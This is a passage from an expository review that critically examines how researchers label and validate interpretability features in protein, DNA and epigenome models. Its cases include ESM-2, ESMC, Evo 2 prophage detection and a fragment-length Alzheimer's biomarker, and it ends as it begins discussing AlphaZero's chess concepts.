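In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared 433 Swiss-Prot concepts with SAE features from the smallest version of ESM-2, the model that the nanobody study later fine-tuned. They trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of the model's six layers and ran the SAEs on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins.

They rescaled each feature so that its largest activation was 1, and counted an amino acid as active if the feature's activation there exceeded a threshold. For each feature-concept pair, they tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one with the best score. The score combines precision, the share of active amino acids that lie inside the concept, with recall, which is normally the share of the concept's amino acids that are active.

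Ordinary recall treats some very good features as failures. Feature 7653 is active on two conserved positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes. It found both positions in all 45 of these enzymes in the test set and was active nowhere else, so its precision was 1. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if at least one amino acid in it was active:

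precision = active amino acids inside the concept / all active amino acids

recall = domains with an active amino acid / all domains

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With ordinary recall, feature 7653 would have an F1 of about 0.02. With recall by domain, it has an F1 of 1.

Raising the threshold can increase precision but lower recall. Suppose the test proteins contain 50 zinc fingers. At a threshold of 0.5, a feature is active on 120 amino acids, 90 of them in zinc fingers, and it finds 45 of the 50 zinc fingers. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82. At a threshold of 0.8, the feature is active on 60 amino acids, 57 of them in zinc fingers, but it finds only 30 of the 50. Precision rises to 0.95, recall falls to 0.6 and F1 falls to 0.74, so the lower threshold is better by F1.

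With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, each layer allows about 22 million comparisons. To guard against chance matches, Simon and Zou picked the feature-concept pairs with an F1 above 0.5 on half of the proteins and counted only those that exceeded 0.5 again on the other half. They describe splitting the proteins evenly, not by family, so a feature could pass by recognising relatives of proteins in the first half.

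### Neurons, shuffled weights and larger models

By this count, SAE features matched far more concepts than single neurons did. A layer had up to 2,548 matching features covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 matching neurons covering 15 concepts.

Comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the gain, because a layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. The shares would be 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The true share of features may be lower, since the paper's methods count pairs of feature and concept, and the paper reports elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features. The number of concepts covered is better evidence. A layer's 320 neurons could have covered 143 concepts with one neuron each, but they covered 15. However, a neuron that matches no Swiss-Prot concept can have a meaning. Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues automatically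 generated descriptions of every neuron in a protein model and found that individual neurons responded selectively to many biochemical and structural properties.

As a null model, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each set of ESM-2's weights, trained new SAEs and repeated the matching. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. Automatic label scores failed this kind of test on language models because a model with random weights still preserves information about the words in its input. It preserves information about amino acids too, but a glycine at one position is very weak evidence about whether that position lies in a recombinase.

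The control shows that the matches depend on training, but it doesn't show that the features track domains rather than short sequence patterns typical of those domains. Testing this would require comparing the features' F1 with the F1 that a direct search for such patterns can reach. Neither neurons nor shuffled weights provide that baseline, and it could be high. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, ran a standard pattern-finding program on features from the same small ESM-2 model. For 78% of the features in layer 4, the program found a sequence pattern that predicted the active positions better than chance.

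The number of matches also depends on the size of the model. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied the same F1 method to a version of ESM-2 with three billion weights. Its features matched 233 of 476 concepts, compared with 72 or 95 for the smallest version, depending on the type of SAE. They matched about three-quarters of the concepts for whole domains but only about 15% of those for short motifs. If no feature matches a concept, therefore, a larger model may still represent it, or it may be a concept that this kind of SAE tends to miss.

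### One database label, several features

An F1 above 0.5 is a lenient standard for labelling a feature. Three of Simon and Zou's features matched the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. One had an F1 of 0.998 and responded only to these receptors. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 and responded to barrel-shaped proteins more generally, so the label was too narrow for them. If a feature finds every labelled domain, an F1 of 0.611 means a precision of 0.44, so more than half of the amino acids it activates on are outside the concept. At an F1 of 0.5, two-thirds are outside it.

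A label can also be too coarse even when F1 is perfect, because the score credits a feature for activating anywhere in a domain. Feature 7653 is labeled "tyrosine recombinase domain," but it picks out two particular positions.

Setlur and colleagues tried to describe features in finer detail by the shape of the protein around each active position. For every amino acid, they took the 21 positions centred on it and computed 44 numbers describing how the chain bends and twists there, which parts of it touch and roughly which amino acids it contains. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active. Four features that shared the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" were active in different parts of that domain. In layer 4, 78% of the features that shared a database label had clearly different geometric profiles, meaning that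 their classifiers relied on different measurements. This result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often two classifiers trained for the same feature differ by as much.

In layer 4, geometry predicted the active positions significantly better than chance for 93% of features, compared with 61% for database labels, but the significance test was easy to pass. It compared each prediction with 100 versions in which the active positions had been shuffled within each protein. Shuffling breaks up runs of neighbouring active positions, so a feature that is active in runs can look more predictable than it is. Predictions based on simple facts about where an amino acid sits in the chain passed the same test for 79% of features. On 10,000 new proteins, the geometric predictions scored above 0.3 for only 18% of the geometrically annotated features in layer 4, and above 0.6 for 6%, on a scale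 where chance is about 0.01 and 1 is perfect.

Setlur and colleagues also acknowledge some circularity, because most of the shapes are predictions by AlphaFold, another neural network. They did check a small number against structures determined by experiment. As a first causal test, they switched off 200 features one at a time and examined ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch. For many features, this changed the geometric property in question more than switching off a comparable control feature did.

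The geometric approach is useful for unfamiliar concepts because it doesn't need a name for them. Researchers can test a description such as "a twisted sheet that folds back on itself" on any protein with a known or predicted shape, even if nobody has entered the concept in a database.

### When the database is silent

Databases of protein patterns have large gaps. Hou and colleagues point out that experimenters have to find regions with the same function and then align them to identify a motif, and that a leading database of short motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025. It is therefore common for a feature to be active where no known label applies, and this proves little by itself.

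Simon and Zou describe a feature that revealed a missing label in Swiss-Prot. Feature 939 is active on one conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal in a family of enzymes. Every protein that activated it strongly had a Swiss-Prot label for the motif except B2GFH1. The sequence around the active position in B2GFH1 closely resembled the labelled motifs, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif recorded for the protein in InterPro, which combines many protein databases. The feature had correctly identified a motif missing from the protein's Swiss-Prot entry, but the motif itself was already known.

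InterPro confirmed only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, so the evidence for its exact position is the resemblance. The same kind of lookup confirmed a missing label for a domain in a large family of protein-cutting enzymes. A third example has less support. One feature is active next to where an enzyme binds a sugar-carrying molecule, and Simon and Zou used the recorded binding sites of one protein to propose sites in others. They could not confirm the proposed sites in any database and say that the proposals need further work.

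These examples show that activity outside the labels can be correct, but not how often it is. To estimate that, someone would have to check a random sample of such cases, including those that look like mistakes.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) searched for missing entries more systematically in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. They matched features to more than 20 sources of annotations and compared the shapes of the regions where each feature was active. They found missing labels for at least 491 proteins in CATH, a database that classifies protein shapes. These are known concepts in unrecorded places, since CATH must already have a class for a shape before a label for it can be missing. They also found 615 features whose active regions kept a consistent shape in unannotated proteins known only from DNA collected in the environment. This consistency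 makes a simple error less likely, but it does not distinguish a missing entry from a new concept.

Missing entries also distort the F1 scores, because counting them as negatives can make a correct label look worse than it is. Suppose a feature is active on one amino acid in each of 100 labelled domains and on 20 amino acids elsewhere. Precision is 100/120, or 0.83, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.91. If 15 of the 20 apparent errors lie in real domains that the database lacks, the true precision is 115/120, or 0.96, and the true F1 is 0.98.

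An incomplete database can also make a feature's score too high. If the database and the feature both miss another 50 domains, the true recall is 115/165, or 0.70, and the true F1 is 0.81. A researcher therefore can't assume that a feature is better than its score just because the database is incomplete.

Arguing that a concept is new requires looking beyond the first database. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features, partly to cover the large majority that match no Swiss-Prot concept. One of these features responded to a hexapeptide beta helix, in which a protein chain made of short repeating units winds into a coil. Swiss-Prot had no label for this structure, but biologists had already named it. A feature that predicts something measurable and matches nothing in any database is more promising. Adams and colleagues treat such features as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms,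 and the evidence supports no stronger claim until an experiment is done.

An experiment can settle a case that databases cannot. Until 2023, nobody had established what reaction the human protein TMEM68 carries out. Two groups then showed that it makes a type of fat and stops working if the amino acid at position 130, a histidine, is mutated. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a language model to predict protein structures and function, leaving TMEM68 and its relatives out of the training on functional sites. When the model predicted the protein's function, it gave position 130 more attention than any other of the 324 positions. Erasing the model's stored information about that position lowered its probability that TMEM68 is an enzyme from 0.85 to 0.65, while erasing any of 24 similarly buried positions made no clear difference.

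This was a signal inside a model rather than an SAE feature, and Lu and colleagues say that it was not a discovery, because comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes also points to position 130. They also chose the protein as an example. Across 369 other enzymes, attention identified recorded active sites only about as well as a measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried. But the laboratory result is a better check than another database lookup, because it did not come from a label that the model could have learned.

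Measuring the effects of many mutations at once can similarly check features that already have database labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that proteins lost more function in laboratory tests when a mutation silenced such a feature at more positions. The study used none of these measurements to find or label the features.

### Labels for all 16,384 features of ESMC

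Matching features to concepts one by one leaves most features unnamed. Biohub (2026), a research institute in California, released the protein language model ESMC in May 2026, along with labels for every feature in an SAE. The SAE takes its input from layer 60 of the largest ESMC model, which has six billion weights, and represents each amino acid with 64 of its 16,384 features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of GPT-5 agents wrote the labels. The agents assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, 2,984 to binding sites, 2,254 to domains, 1,189 to catalytic function and the rest to other categories.

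Feature 0 in the public table, *ESMC SAE Features*, is another detector of the Nudix box. Its label also includes similar acidic motifs in other enzymes that bind magnesium, so testing it requires more than checking for Nudix boxes. Feature 9 is harder to interpret. Its label begins with repeats in collagen, the protein that strengthens skin and bone, then adds segments that cross cell membranes and stretches rich in proline and glycine. The table lists it as active in 50.7 million proteins, about 24% of the reference collection, and collagen can account for only a small part of that. The label may describe a broad property that has no name yet, or it may be a list of unrelated things that happen to activate the same feature.

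The table gives each feature's description, category, strongest examples and frequency, but no score for how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, which documents the SAEs, doesn't report such a test either. Simon and Zou did test their machine-written descriptions, by having Claude use them to predict how strongly each feature would activate on proteins Claude had not seen. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. But the test was fairly easy, because Claude also saw each protein's Swiss-Prot record and didn't have to predict which amino acids the feature would be active on.

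Hu and colleagues used the ESMC features to predict which of 161 classes of reaction each of 974 bacterial and archaeal enzymes carries out. A simple classifier was right for 79% of the enzymes when it used only which features were active, and for 86% when it also used how strongly they were active. Copying the class of the most similar known enzyme was right for 80%, and a classifier using only runs of three amino acids was right for 57%. These are good results for the features, but they aren't evidence that the labels are right, because the classifier doesn't use the labels and would be just as accurate if all 16,384 were shuffled.

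Hu and colleagues use the descriptions only when they look up the features most closely associated with each class. For hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, the top feature's label refers to the arrangement of amino acids that performs the reaction in many of them. This match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test if the agents had already seen that the feature's strongest examples were hydrolases. The shuffled-label control from the language-model studies would be more informative, with an annotator using the descriptions to mark active amino acids in new proteins. For feature 0, those proteins should include enzymes that bind magnesium but lack a Nudix box.

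Biohub says its agents map features "onto known biology from protein databases", so the resulting descriptions can't be used to count how many of the 16,384 concepts are new. The features worth examining for novelty are those whose descriptions fail a good test.

### A prophage feature in Evo 2

The same questions arise for models trained on DNA. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and a prophage is phage DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. Prophages are hard to find because they mutate quickly, lose genes and exchange DNA with their hosts. Most of the accurate search tools look for genes that resemble known phage genes, so they can miss unfamiliar phages.

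Evo 2, a DNA language model from the Arc Institute, came with an SAE in which one feature, number 19746, seemed to detect prophages. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original evidence as an association between the feature's activity and prophage sequences across bacteria and archaea. This association shows that the label is related to the feature, but not how many prophages the feature misses or how often it is active on other DNA.

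Lindsey and colleagues tested this on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had marked 386 prophages. They converted the feature's activity into predicted regions by standardising it within each genome, smoothing it along the DNA, applying a threshold, joining nearby regions and discarding short ones. They standardised by genome because the normal level of the prophage signal differed from one genome to another. They then compared the predictions with the marked prophages using the Matthews correlation coefficient,

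MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

where *TP* and *TN* count correct "prophage" and "not prophage" verdicts, and *FP* and *FN* count false alarms and misses. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Like balanced accuracy, it gives no credit for always answering "not prophage".

| Method | Mean MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a tool that combines known phage genes with a neural network | 0.794 |
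| Classifier trained on Evo 2's internal state | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller DNA model trained for the task | 0.658 |
| Evo 2's feature 19746 | 0.636 |
| megaDNA, a model trained on phage DNA | 0.609 |

A single feature did almost as well as a classifier trained on thousands of labelled fragments, and better than some entire models, so the label "prophage" is not arbitrary. But the feature's performance varied widely between genomes. In some, it was active in the prophages and inactive elsewhere. In others, it was noisy throughout, or active at scattered sites unrelated to prophages. An average of 0.636 could, for example, come from a score of 0.9 on 60% of genomes and 0.24 on the rest.

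Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that it may spread its information about prophages over several features. The label could also be too broad, if the feature responds to something that prophages share in some bacteria but not in others. One could test this by sorting the 386 prophages by phage type and host and checking which ones activate the feature.

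Running the same analysis on a randomised Evo 2 would also help. Lindsey and colleagues did this for linear probes that distinguish phage fragments from bacterial ones. On fragments of 8,000 DNA letters, the MCC was 0.974 for the trained model and 0.704 for one with random weights, so probes can detect much of the difference between phage and bacterial DNA without training the model. The overall proportions of the DNA letters explain little of this, because the classifier on Evo 2 scored at most 0.123 when the team shuffled the letters within each fragment.

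Whole genomes were much harder for the Evo 2 classifier than separate fragments because they contain more DNA that resembles phage DNA, such as the remains of old prophages and other DNA that moves between bacteria. The classifier mistook 4.4% of 2,000-letter bacterial fragments for phage. Across whole genomes, before smoothing and filtering, it wrongly flagged 12.5% of the DNA windows outside known prophages.

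### The 305 unlisted regions

Some of these false alarms might be prophages that the experts had missed. Lindsey and colleagues collected 305 regions outside every marked prophage that at least two of the model versions in their benchmark had flagged. They checked each region by hand for genes that phages need to build their heads and tails, insert their DNA and burst the host cell. They pooled the regions from all the tested models, so the results don't show how many of feature 19746's own false alarms were real prophages.

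| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

One of the 22 likely phages was a region of about 44,000 DNA letters in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*. Fourteen model versions had flagged it, and it contained eight genes for packaging DNA into the head, ten for the tail and three for bursting the cell. But reviewers judged fewer than half of the regions flagged by ten or more versions to be likely phages. Models trained on similar DNA can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

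The benchmark's reference list is therefore incomplete, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their MCC scores are somewhat too low. But only 7% of the unlisted regions were likely phages, and 37% were at least possible phages, so most were not clear prophages that the experts had overlooked.

Even the 22 are new examples of a known concept, because the reviewers recognised them by familiar phage genes. An unfamiliar kind of phage, without recognisable head or tail genes, would probably have been among the 31 unlikely ones. Sequence databases would be little help with such a region, so researchers would have to test whether the bacterium can release a virus from it.

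## DNA fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's disease

Reviewers can check a suspected prophage by looking for phage genes, but they have nothing comparable to look for when checking a sign of disease that doctors don't yet use. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the biology company Prima Mente described a possible sign of this kind, the length of DNA fragments in blood. They had examined Pleiades, a Prima Mente model that detects Alzheimer's disease from this DNA, and concluded that it relies mostly on fragment length. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* presents fragment length as a new class of biomarker, or measurable sign of disease.

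Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short fragments called cell-free DNA. In cells, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 DNA letters wrap around the core of a spool and another protein stabilises about 20 more. This packaging protects the DNA from the enzymes that cut it, so the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 letters long. Cells package their DNA differently, so fragment lengths carry some information about the cells that died. Methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active, also carries information about those cells.

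### Nine features

*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced Pleiades in three sizes, and Goodfire studied the largest, with 7 billion weights. Its training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA letter or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente selected DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. A second network combined Pleiades' internal states into a summary of each region, combined those summaries into one per person, and predicted the diagnosis from that.

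Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. They read a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well. To find out which signals the disease classifier uses, the team also trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. In its usual form, the method gives a feature with activation *z* the credit

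*z* · ∂*y*/∂*z*

where *y* is the classifier's output and ∂*y*/∂*z* is how fast the output changes as the feature gets stronger. A feature with an activation of 3 that raises the output by 0.2 per unit gets a credit of 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

This is better evidence than a probe score that the classifier uses the nine features, but the credit is only an estimate based on very small changes. A more direct test would switch the features off and check whether the classifier still detects the disease. Goodfire doesn't describe such a test, or a comparison with a randomised Pleiades. Length is one of the simplest properties of a fragment, so a network with random weights might well pass it on. If a disease classifier worked equally well on a randomised Pleiades, length could still be a sign of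 Alzheimer's, but the model's training would have had nothing to do with finding it.

The team also plotted the model's internal states for the fragments in three dimensions and found that they lie along a U-shaped curve, ordered by fragment length. The curve bends differently near some lengths, including 167 base pairs, and Goodfire suggests that the model represents these lengths more precisely. This evidence is hard to assess because Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. Also, 167 is the most common length in blood DNA, so a model trained on that DNA would be expected to represent it well whether or not it matters in Alzheimer's.

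### What the surprise is worth

The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's and cell-free DNA had concentrated on it. Researchers who read their own expectations into a model usually give a concept the name they already had in mind, so an unexpected name like fragment length is some evidence that this didn't happen.

But the surprise is evidence only against the possibility that the team projected methylation onto the model. Length was among the few quantities the team probed for, and cancer researchers had been measuring it for years. A team that compares features with a short list of candidates will tend to choose the best candidate on the list, much as Network Dissection labeled a neuron "pool table" because it had no better label available. Fragments also differ in the sequences at their ends, for example, which the probes Goodfire describes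 did not cover.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, report that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. A feature that partly tracked methylation could therefore correlate with length. A feature that counted tokens could too, and its count would also depend on methylation if each methyl group takes up its own token.

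Researchers can separate these explanations more easily in a DNA model than in a laboratory because they can edit the model's input. They could remove the methyl groups from a fragment without changing its length, or shorten it while keeping the same proportion of methylated letters, and see which edit changes the nine features. They could also trim every fragment to 100 letters. If Pleiades still distinguished patients from controls, it could not be relying mainly on length.

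### Eleven measures out of 2,478

Goodfire next tried to distil its finding by replacing the large model with a simple classifier that uses only fragment length, the quantity the features seem to track. The team computed seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates.

To reduce differences between laboratory batches, the team replaced each measure with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose a region's fragments have a median length of 160 letters, the twentieth shortest of the 354 medians. The region's value is then 20, and it would still be 20 if a laboratory procedure had shortened every fragment by five letters. The classifier can therefore detect whether patients' fragments are unusually short or long in some regions compared with others, but not whether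 they are shorter overall.

The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. There were many more measures than people, so some measures were bound to differ between patients and controls by chance. The team therefore drew 100 bootstrap samples (random draws from the same people, with repeats allowed) and kept the 11 measures that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. The team then combined these measures in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

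Bootstrapping removes measures that depend on a few unusual people. But all the samples come from the same 81 people, so a chance difference between the two groups will recur in most of them. For example, if each sample kept every measure that differed at *p* < 0.05, about three of the 2,478 would remain even if none were related to the disease.

The share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core was especially common among the surviving features, which came from regions associated with both brain and immune cells. Some of these regions lie within 10,000 DNA letters of genes with a known or plausible role in Alzheimer's. This adds little evidence, because the team had chosen the regions for their relevance to cell types involved in the disease.

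The simple classifier seems to have been trained on the diagnoses, not on Pleiades' predictions. Its success is therefore evidence that fragment length carries information about the diagnosis, but it doesn't confirm that Pleiades uses that information. Running both classifiers on the same people and checking whether they make the same mistakes would be a better test of the distillation.

### Twenty-five people

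The team tested its classifiers on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA (the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing). These people differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and their blood may also have been collected and sequenced differently. These differences make the test much more informative than one on people held out from the original 81, who would share any peculiarity of the first study.

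Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random control (0.5 for guessing). Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to two kinds of measures used in earlier studies, methylation and estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measures used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
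| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the AUROC. Suppose the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 controls. That would make 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. If one patient's score dropped from above all the controls to below them all, perhaps because of a badly stored sample, 13 pairs would change and the AUROC would fall to about 0.70.

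The result for length is probably better than guessing, since its interval starts at 0.56. Goodfire also concludes that length "generalizes better" than the older measures, which the data don't settle. The interval for methylation extends to 0.79, so methylation could be as good as length appears to be. Overlapping intervals don't by themselves rule out a real difference, but we can estimate how uncertain the difference is. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be

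(0.78 − 0.55) ± 1.96 · √(0.10² + 0.13²)

or about −0.09 to 0.55. The errors are probably not independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, and a positive correlation would narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower end would be about zero. So length may well be the better predictor, but a difference this size could also be chance. There is even less evidence that the other measures add something to length, since 0.84 is only slightly above 0.78.

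Goodfire acknowledges that its samples are small and come from a limited population and place, and that its intervals are wide. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, as it usually is, measuring the AUROC to within 0.05 would take about 380 people.

### What Parkinson's adds

To test whether the signal was specific to Alzheimer's, the team ran its final classifier on data from a study of Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), no better than guessing. If the classifier detected something common to people with any brain disease, such as general ill health or the remains of dying nerve cells, it should have done better.

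However, a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's data would also score about 0.5 on Parkinson's data. To show that the classifier detects Alzheimer's, the Parkinson's dataset would have to include some Alzheimer's patients, and the classifier would have to identify them. Goodfire also suggests that the result could help doctors tell the two diseases apart. Testing that would require comparing Alzheimer's patients with Parkinson's patients, but this test presumably compared Parkinson's patients with healthy people.

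### New to Alzheimer's research?

Fragment length is an established concept in cancer research. Liu and colleagues trace the study of fragmentation patterns to a 2012 patent that used the shorter fragments of cancer patients to distinguish them from healthy people. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection*, a review by Starkey, Wojewodzic and Rzecki (2026), reports that fragments from tumours are typically 10 to 20 letters shorter than those from healthy cells. Goodfire itself cites the cancer research. It claims that fragment length also predicts Alzheimer's disease, which nobody had used it to predict before.

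Using fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's also has a precedent. Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and colleagues, who compared DNA fragments from Alzheimer's patients and healthy older people. The total amount of DNA was similar, but the patients had significantly less at the peaks of about 166 and 500 letters. Five months before Goodfire published, Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova (2025) also suggested using differences in fragmentation to diagnose Alzheimer's, in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*. They were probably describing the same abstract, so the two reviews count as one piece of evidence. That evidence still refutes the broad claim that nobody had connected fragment length with Alzheimer's.

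Researchers had also looked at fragment length in other diseases of the brain and nerves. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, studied it in 48 people with stroke and 20 healthy people. Heuer (2024) reported in a poster that patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, had shorter fragments than healthy people in two separate cohorts. Heuer called the use of fragmentation in neurodegenerative conditions "unexplored", apparently unaware of the conference abstract on Alzheimer's from four years earlier.

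*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2025 study, found a median fragment length of 167 letters in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference easily explained by chance (*p* = 0.451). The researchers looked at length only to check the quality of their samples before measuring methylation. Their result is evidence against a large overall shortening in patients, but it doesn't contradict Goodfire's classifier, which ignores overall length.

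For the same reason, the 2020 abstract does not anticipate everything in Goodfire's study. Its peaks describe all of a person's fragments together, whereas the classifier compares particular regions within each person. The 11 measures and their test in a second cohort may therefore be new. In one place, Goodfire makes the narrower claim that nobody had explored the "systematic application" of fragment analysis to Alzheimer's, which may be correct. One of the two reviews Goodfire cites, *The Potential of cfDNA as Biomarker*, describes research on cell-free DNA in Alzheimer's and similar diseases as limited. An idea's absence from such a small literature is only weak evidence that it is new, because few people have had the chance to publish it.

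Researchers might have found the signal without Pleiades. Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", choosing which of many possible signals to test first. But length is an obvious candidate to anyone who knows the cancer research, which the team drew on when it chose its seven measures. The final comparison of length, methylation and cell types did not require a language model. To show that looking inside the model saved work, researchers would need a longer list of candidates, ranked by their importance to the model before any were tested on patients.

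### The model and the disease

Even if Pleiades relies on fragment length, patients' fragments might differ in length for reasons unrelated to the disease. Goodfire acknowledges this possibility and says that only experiments could establish a biological mechanism.

Age differences between patients and controls are a common problem in studies like this. Starkey and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which patients were about 6 to 11 years older than controls on average, and a study of several cancers in which they were 7 to 11 years older. In the main Alzheimer's cohort, patients and controls were well matched for age and sex, so age is less likely to explain the result.

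Even when patients and controls are well matched, their blood may have been handled differently. When blood waits too long in one common type of tube, the amount of DNA from white blood cells increases, and Liu and colleagues warn that the tube and the delay can both change the pattern of fragment lengths. Eating can also change it. In a study they cite, healthy people had more fragments of 70 to 150 letters half an hour after a meal, and the change had reversed after two hours. If patients gave blood at a clinic after breakfast and controls came to a research centre without eating, a classifier could learn the difference between the visits rather than a sign of the disease. It could also learn the difference between sequencing batches if a laboratory put most of the patients in one batch and most of the controls in another.

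Converting measures to ranks removes any effect that shortens all fragments equally. It may not remove the effect of extra DNA from white blood cells, because cell types package their DNA differently and the extra fragments could change some regions more than others. The second cohort protects better against this, since the same problem would have to occur there in the same direction to produce the same result. But dementia studies often recruit patients differently from healthy volunteers, so the same problem could occur in both cohorts.

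Researchers could test this by taking two tubes of blood from the same person, processing one immediately and the other after several hours, and comparing the classifier's scores. They could also compare scores from blood taken before and after a meal. If the scores changed as much as they differ between patients and controls, the result in the second cohort would be much less convincing. In any new study, each sequencing batch should contain samples from both patients and controls, and laboratory staff should not know which are which.

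Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* is a customer story about Prima Mente, which wants approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page advertises the work as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use), without mentioning the limits that the study acknowledges. These interests make an independent test more valuable, though they don't make the result wrong.

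Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way. By early December 2026, neither company seemed to have published the results, and no outsider seemed to have published detailed criticism. Prima Mente's training data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis. But they can test the distilled classifier without Pleiades if they have the classifier's 11 measures and their weights, and suitable DNA data from patients.

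Prima Mente may soon have enough patients to run a larger test. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, the company is using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. It could fix the 11 measures and their weights in advance, then apply them to people at sites whose data were not used to choose them. It could also check the clinical diagnoses with protein tests. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared four blood tests since May 2025, the first of which helps doctors assess whether a patient has the protein plaques typical of the disease.

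## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters

Researchers have claimed that AlphaZero's network represents chess ideas the world's best players did not have, and that those players can learn them. This is a bolder claim than the Alzheimer's one, where fragment length was already a familiar quantity and only its link to the disease was supposed to be new. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described their search for such ideas in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and published a revised account as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

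AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search tries out many lines of play, uses the network to evaluate the positions they reach, and picks the most promising line. Researchers can compare a new chess concept with centuries of recorded games and see whether experts can use it, but they don't have an exact record to check it against, as they do with Othello-GPT's board.

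### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for concepts that chess players already knew, before anyone had searched for new ones. It defined a concept as a formula that computes a number from a position. One of the simplest gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose builders had written formulas for ideas such as king safety. The team trained linear probes to predict these numbers from each layer of the network, using positions from human games.

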